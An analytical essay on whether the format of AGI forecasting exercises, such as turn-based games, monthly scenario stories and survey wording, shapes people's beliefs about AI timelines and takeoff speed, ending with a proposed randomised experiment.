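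An AI company faces few of the usual delays in adopting AI. The people who build the AI also use it, they can change their own working methods, and they don't need a regulator's approval to let it write code. A company with 5,000 staff employs about one in 30,000 American workers, so it could automate all its research without noticeably changing the results of a national survey.

Narayanan replied that the rest of the world would still change gradually, whatever happened inside AI companies. But he also said that evidence Cotra had described would "substantially change" his views. In her example, a company's internal trials and records showed that AI was trusted across very broad areas to work at the level of a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

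METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before meets part of that description. The finding is evidence that AI was deeply adopted in research, but not that it was running purchasing or managing large budgets. The newsletter's 2025 guide had already acknowledged that its thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

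The remaining disagreement is about where AI can learn. If it needs feedback from real organisations, as Narayanan thinks, slow adoption will slow progress in capability too. Cotra suggested that skills learned from code, games and simulations might carry over to messier work, and Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit. If Cotra is right, a laboratory could build a very capable AI before most firms had learned to use the previous one, and the adoption lag would delay the benefits of takeoff more than takeoff itself. The lag would also offer little protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May.

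### Lag against multiplier

There is much more historical evidence for an adoption lag than for a progress multiplier. Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in well over a hundred countries, while the multiplier of 25 in the *AI 2027* forecast relied heavily on five interviews and the opinions of eight friends. History gives good reason to expect that reorganising a large institution around a new technology will take years, and it shows that forecasters can easily mistake early enthusiasm for deep use.

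The historical record gives much less support to any particular number for AI's adoption lag. Electricity's 40 years and the 45-year average measure different things, newer technologies have spread faster, and somebody still has to judge which past technologies AI resembles. The multiplier used to be weaker than the lag here too, but METR has now measured a speed-up in AI development itself, at a company where it matters. Most of that evidence is secret, and the later multipliers are still guesses. No comparable measurement shows how long firms take to reorganise around AI.

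A forecaster could therefore reasonably assume a high multiplier for what Anthropic can build in 2027 and a long lag before an insurer puts it to use. These assumptions would conflict only if Anthropic needed the insurer's experience to build the next model, or if the next model could do the insurer's reorganising.

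## Whether the format shapes beliefs or beliefs choose the format

A forecaster can combine rapid AI research with slow adoption, but most AGI scenarios concentrate on one or the other. Formats can cause this split only if they set a pace, the conclusions depend on that pace, participants accept it without much argument, and people come away believing it.

### From turn length to pace

A scenario's time-step alone does not determine how fast events move. A dated story can describe stagnation, as the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" does, and a snapshot of 2030 can include superintelligence.

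The time available for play often limits how late AGI can arrive in a game. Suppose a game starts from present-day AI, has to reach AGI by the end of the session and has room for six turns. AGI then arrives within 12 years if each turn covers two years, or within 18 months if each covers three months. A designer with no opinion about when AGI will arrive would still have to choose a turn length, and that choice would set the latest possible date. People who write scenarios have more freedom because they can always add entries. The idea that formats set the pace therefore fits short games about the arrival of AGI better than stories or snapshots.

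### Whether anyone objects

Players who doubt how fast AI improves in a game have little time to object. In a 30-minute round, a 20-minute argument about the pace leaves 10 minutes for everything else.

Some players object anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players of *Intelligence Rising* often objected to a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". They were objecting to corporate power rather than speed, but their objections show that players don't accept everything a facilitator tells them. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants questioned the technical claims behind the timelines and disagreed about how much time was left. Readers have more time to object, and FutureSearch's forecasters gave slower forecasts within *AI 2027*'s own framework.

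Players are least likely to challenge the pace when they know little about AI and the schedule is tight. Even then, their silence is weak evidence that they believe the pace is realistic, since people accept all sorts of rules for the sake of a game.

### "Suppose AI moves this fast"

In some exercises, the conclusions clearly depend on the pace. The animal advocates in Warsaw found that their campaigns had no time to work, which would be less of a problem over 20 years. But an organiser can reply that the fast pace was deliberate, because Sentient Futures designed the game to test whether the movement's strategies would survive fast AI progress and geopolitical stress. A conclusion such as "if AI moves this fast, mass campaigns will fail" can be true even if AI turns out to be slow.

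*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by RAND's Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defends conditional exercises in general by comparing AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events because they are plausible and would do great damage, without first agreeing on how likely they are. The paper adds that plans for harder scenarios often work well in easier ones.

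This is a good defence of running the exercise, but it becomes less convincing when somebody has to spend money on the results. Suppose a government can afford either an emergency shutdown plan or a programme to train AI inspectors, and that their benefits, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

| Measure | Benefit if takeoff is fast | Benefit if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown plan | 10 | 1 |
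| Training inspectors | 2 | 5 |

The shutdown plan is the better choice only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in three. Officials can learn a lot about the middle column from a game with a fast clock, but nothing about that chance. If they then fund the plan, they are acting as if the chance is above one in three, perhaps without noticing. The hardest part of the argument to settle is whether the game itself raised their estimate.

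### One event, two dates

Surveys of AI researchers show that the form of a question can change the answer by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. Instead, they have been more than 60 years apart in all three surveys in the series:

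| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the answers of 352 researchers. The 2023 survey was still the latest large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026. Katja Grace had written in July 2025 that results from a 2024 edition "should be out soon", in reply to a forum post by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

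Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may also have answered about adoption, although both questions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues also read the occupations question this way, describing it as one that requires economic deployment.

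The question about tasks allows a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues asked about the same event in two formats and assigned researchers to them at random. Half received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the event reached each one. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability for each. The even-odds date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

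The list of dates is the closest thing in the surveys to a game's clock. A list that runs to 50 years may suggest that the event could be a long way off, much as a game with 12 years of turns might. But the survey result shows only that a question's format affects answers given on the spot. Nobody in the survey spent four hours thinking about the question, and their answers might have been different a week later.

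The same researchers also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median researcher gave only a 20 per cent chance that progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of AI being able to do every task, and a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. Some of the difference must come from the shorter period and from the word "could" in the argument. Still, the results are what one would expect if people find a future more likely once someone explains how it could happen.

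A headline date can also be conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as its expert panel's median date for AGI. The experts estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent, so a typical expert gave AGI only about half that chance, or 40 per cent, by 2050.

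People with little evidence probably rely more on the format. In 2023, the researchers thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. By October 2026, it had solved hundreds of important open problems. The specialists' uncertainty about their own field may help explain why the wording of a question can move their dates so far.

### Imagining a future and listing its steps

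In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Readers of a story that dates the steps to AGI have to imagine more than Carroll's participants did, and for longer.

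Detail has a similar effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The students put natural causes at 58 per cent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. Splitting up unnatural causes raised their total from 32 to 53 per cent. Breaking a possibility into parts, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, reminds people of ways it could happen.

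Detailed scenarios can distort experts' judgment too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the various outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among the more open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, than among those who organised their thinking around one big idea. A vivid AGI scenario might therefore sway an open-minded official more easily than a stubborn one.

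This applies to forecasts of slow change as well as fast takeoff. *AI 2027* unpacks an intelligence explosion into monthly events. Narayanan and Kapoor unpack slow diffusion into four stages, with examples of what can delay each one. If unpacking works as Tversky and Koehler found, each account should make the future it describes seem more likely, and a reader of both should end up with probabilities that add up to too much.

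Listing steps can also make a process seem slower. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked people how long tasks such as holiday shopping and formatting a document would take. People who first listed the parts of a task gave longer estimates, and the effect was greater for complicated tasks. This might explain some of the gap in the AI surveys, since the researchers who considered particular jobs beforehand gave later dates.

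A monthly story could therefore make its timeline seem either more or less plausible to readers. It presents each step as having already happened by a certain date, which makes the whole sequence easier to imagine. But a reader who treats the same entries as a list of work to be done may start to wonder how it all fits into one year. The second effect could be useful to a forecaster. Someone who expects AGI in two years could list everything an AI company still has to do and check whether two years still seems like enough.

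### What people take away

The published evidence on *Intelligence Rising* players comes from the people who ran the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they observed that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". Playing made the idea of transformative AI seem normal and let people discuss ideas they might have considered too speculative at work. Players tended to worry about privacy, misinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, and about catastrophic risks later.

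It is hard to tell how much of this outlasted the game. Players who reach the top of a technology tree will talk about catastrophic risks because the game has put those risks in front of them. The facilitators also had a reason to look for changed minds, since raising awareness of such risks is one of the game's two stated purposes. They warn that they are reporting only impressions from talking to players during and just after games. A separate evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues, based on surveys and interviews with participants, was still forthcoming when the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues appeared in *Futures* in February 2025.

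Many players arrived with some confidence in their own views about AI progress, and the facilitators thought they left more aware of how uncertain it was. This counts against the idea that players adopt the pace of the game. A player who goes from "AGI in 40 years" to "I don't know, it could be ten" has moved towards the game's pace without accepting it.

The facilitators had far more exposure to the games than any player. They still struggle to accept what continued rapid progress would mean, and say the experience can be hard to reconcile with daily life. All of them expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years. But ChatGPT appeared halfway through the period they describe, so their views might have changed just as much if they had never run a game.

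A before-and-after survey would give better evidence, and one exists for a related kind of event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and his coauthor on the paper, Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him on stage. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys, which asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

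| How much they already knew | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average for everyone rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The survey also measured belief in a danger after people heard an argument for it, and did not test whether playing a game changes how fast people expect events to happen.

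The differences between the groups matter more here than the average. If games work in the same way, a fast clock would most influence newcomers, such as students or officials on their first AI assignment. It would barely influence people who already think about AGI for a living, whose disagreement the claim about formats tries to explain. However, only ten people in the audience called themselves experts, and just two of them changed their answers.

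Imagining a crisis can also change beliefs in an unexpected direction. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online post, the researcher describes a pilot with 42 members of a chat group for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being a US president whose advisers recommend attacking China because its AI has started to improve itself. Thirty-eight per cent of them authorised the strike. Yet they gave higher chances of cooperation over the next 100 years than the other participants did:

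| Event | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories | 23% | 28% |
| A joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

The sample is small, and the combined result is only just statistically significant. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people come to expect whatever they have imagined. They might respond to a frightening scenario by thinking harder about how governments would avoid it. Similarly, after a game with a very fast takeoff, some players might expect governments to slow AI down.

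### Beliefs that came first

*AI 2027* is a good test of the rival explanation, that authors choose a format to suit the pace they already expect. Lifland told AXRP that the date in the story was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. For a practice draft that it later scrapped, the team took the speed of takeoff from a simplified version of Davidson's model. It then worked on the story and its supporting forecasts side by side, using the timelines and takeoff models mostly as sanity checks. Lifland calls these models mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". The team made the forecast of computing power early, however, and put its numbers straight into the story.

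So the belief in 2027 came before both the monthly entries and the published model that seemed to support it. The models still had some use, because the team would have rewritten the story if its timelines model had led it to think 2027 was implausible.

The team's later forecasts also suggest that the story had little influence on what its authors expected. Their median dates moved later during 2025, although the story did not change. If writing *AI 2040*, a much slower story, had made them expect slow progress, their forecasts should then have moved later again. Instead, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward to 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. New data about AI research seems to have affected their forecasts far more than either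 story did.

The team did learn something about politics from the format, however. Lifland told AXRP that they spent some time trying to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had longer than two or three months to make AI safe. Everything they came up with seemed unrealistic, and Lifland thought this was valuable to know. But they were working within a story that left only a few months. With five more years, they might have found several believable treaties. An author can therefore choose a timeline to fit an existing belief about technology and then draw new beliefs about governments from it.

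Interviews can hold the format constant. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The format can't have caused that difference, since it was the same for both groups. Company researchers may have seen better models, or people who expect an explosion may be keener to work where it would start. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree about timelines.

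Forecasters' best guesses don't fully explain the timeline in every case, though. *Intelligence Rising* deliberately uses a faster pace than its designers expected in reality, and *AI 2027* kept its date after Kokotajlo's median had moved.

### Who the exercise is for

The audience often determines the format. RAND describes its Day After games as "portable, time-efficient tools" for policymakers, company leaders and others. Senior officials can spare two hours and know how a meeting of the Principals Committee works, so a crisis set in one room suits them whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

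The AI Futures Project wanted to reach a much wider public. Lifland said that a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The team added a second ending partly because it worried that a single one would make it look overconfident. Here too, the choice of a story had much more to do with readers than with how fast AI improves.

Sponsors can shape an exercise before anyone designs it. Of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games, 22 were paid workshops. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, often in circles already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences. A ministry that considers AGI a fantasy is unlikely to commission a game about it, and would probably ask for one about procurement or jobs if it wanted to discuss AI. People who play fast AGI games may therefore expect faster progress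 than other people do, even before the game starts.

Format and belief could be strongly linked even if neither causes the other. AI-safety groups worry about takeoff and write for the public, while security institutions worry about preparedness and brief officials. A survey that asked people which exercises they had attended and when they expected AGI would find a pattern, but it couldn't show what caused it.

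### An experiment with two clocks

A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to two versions of one exercise. Both would have six rounds, and each round would have the same briefing and the same AI in both versions. A round would represent three months in one version and a year in the other, so the games would cover 18 months and six years. Only the stated length of a round would differ, so players in both versions would make the same number of decisions per doubling of AI capability. A third group would spend the same amount of time on an exercise unrelated to AI.

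Everyone would forecast when AGI will arrive and how long takeoff will last before the session, immediately afterwards and two months later. Because the form of the question affects the answers so much, half would get questions with fixed years and half would get questions with fixed probabilities, and each person would keep the same form throughout. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the study would count how often players challenged the pace. At the end, each group would rank the same list of policies.

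The experiment would also test the rival explanation if it showed participants both formats before the assignment and asked which they would choose if they were designing the game. If people who expect AGI soon usually pick the three-month rounds, beliefs influence the choice of format. The random assignment would show whether the format also influences beliefs, because some people would get the format they didn't want.

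| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The three-month group expects faster progress than the one-year group two months later | The clock changes beliefs |
| The difference is there after the game but gone two months later | The clock changes answers for a while |
| Both groups expect AGI sooner, by the same amount | Playing any AGI game has an effect, whatever its clock |
| The groups give different advice but the same forecasts | Players treat the pace as a supposition |
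| Forecasts don't move, but they predict which clock people prefer | Beliefs choose the format |

Players in the same session influence one another, so the researcher would need more people than for an ordinary survey. Girven's figures for RAND work out at about 13 players per session. If each session had 12 players, and a tenth of the variation in their answers came from which session they attended, the researcher would need about 11 sessions with each clock to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. RAND ran more than twice that many sessions in a year. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 88 sessions in all, although using the forecasts from before the game would reduce both numbers.

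To measure the effect on beliefs, the umpires would have to give the same results in both versions. Players in a year-long round will expect to finish things that nobody could finish in three months, such as a law or a data centre. If the umpires allow it, the label will no longer be the only difference between the two groups. A second set of sessions could then let results depend on the length of the round, to see how much the advice changes when governments have more time.

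The researcher should recruit newcomers and professional forecasters in roughly equal numbers and analyse them separately. A similar test could study people as they write scenarios. Forecasters would all receive the same evidence about AI, and a coin toss would assign each of them to write a scenario in monthly or yearly entries. They would give their own forecasts before and after writing. They would have to be free to choose how much AI improves in each entry, because otherwise the researcher would be assigning the pace along with the format.
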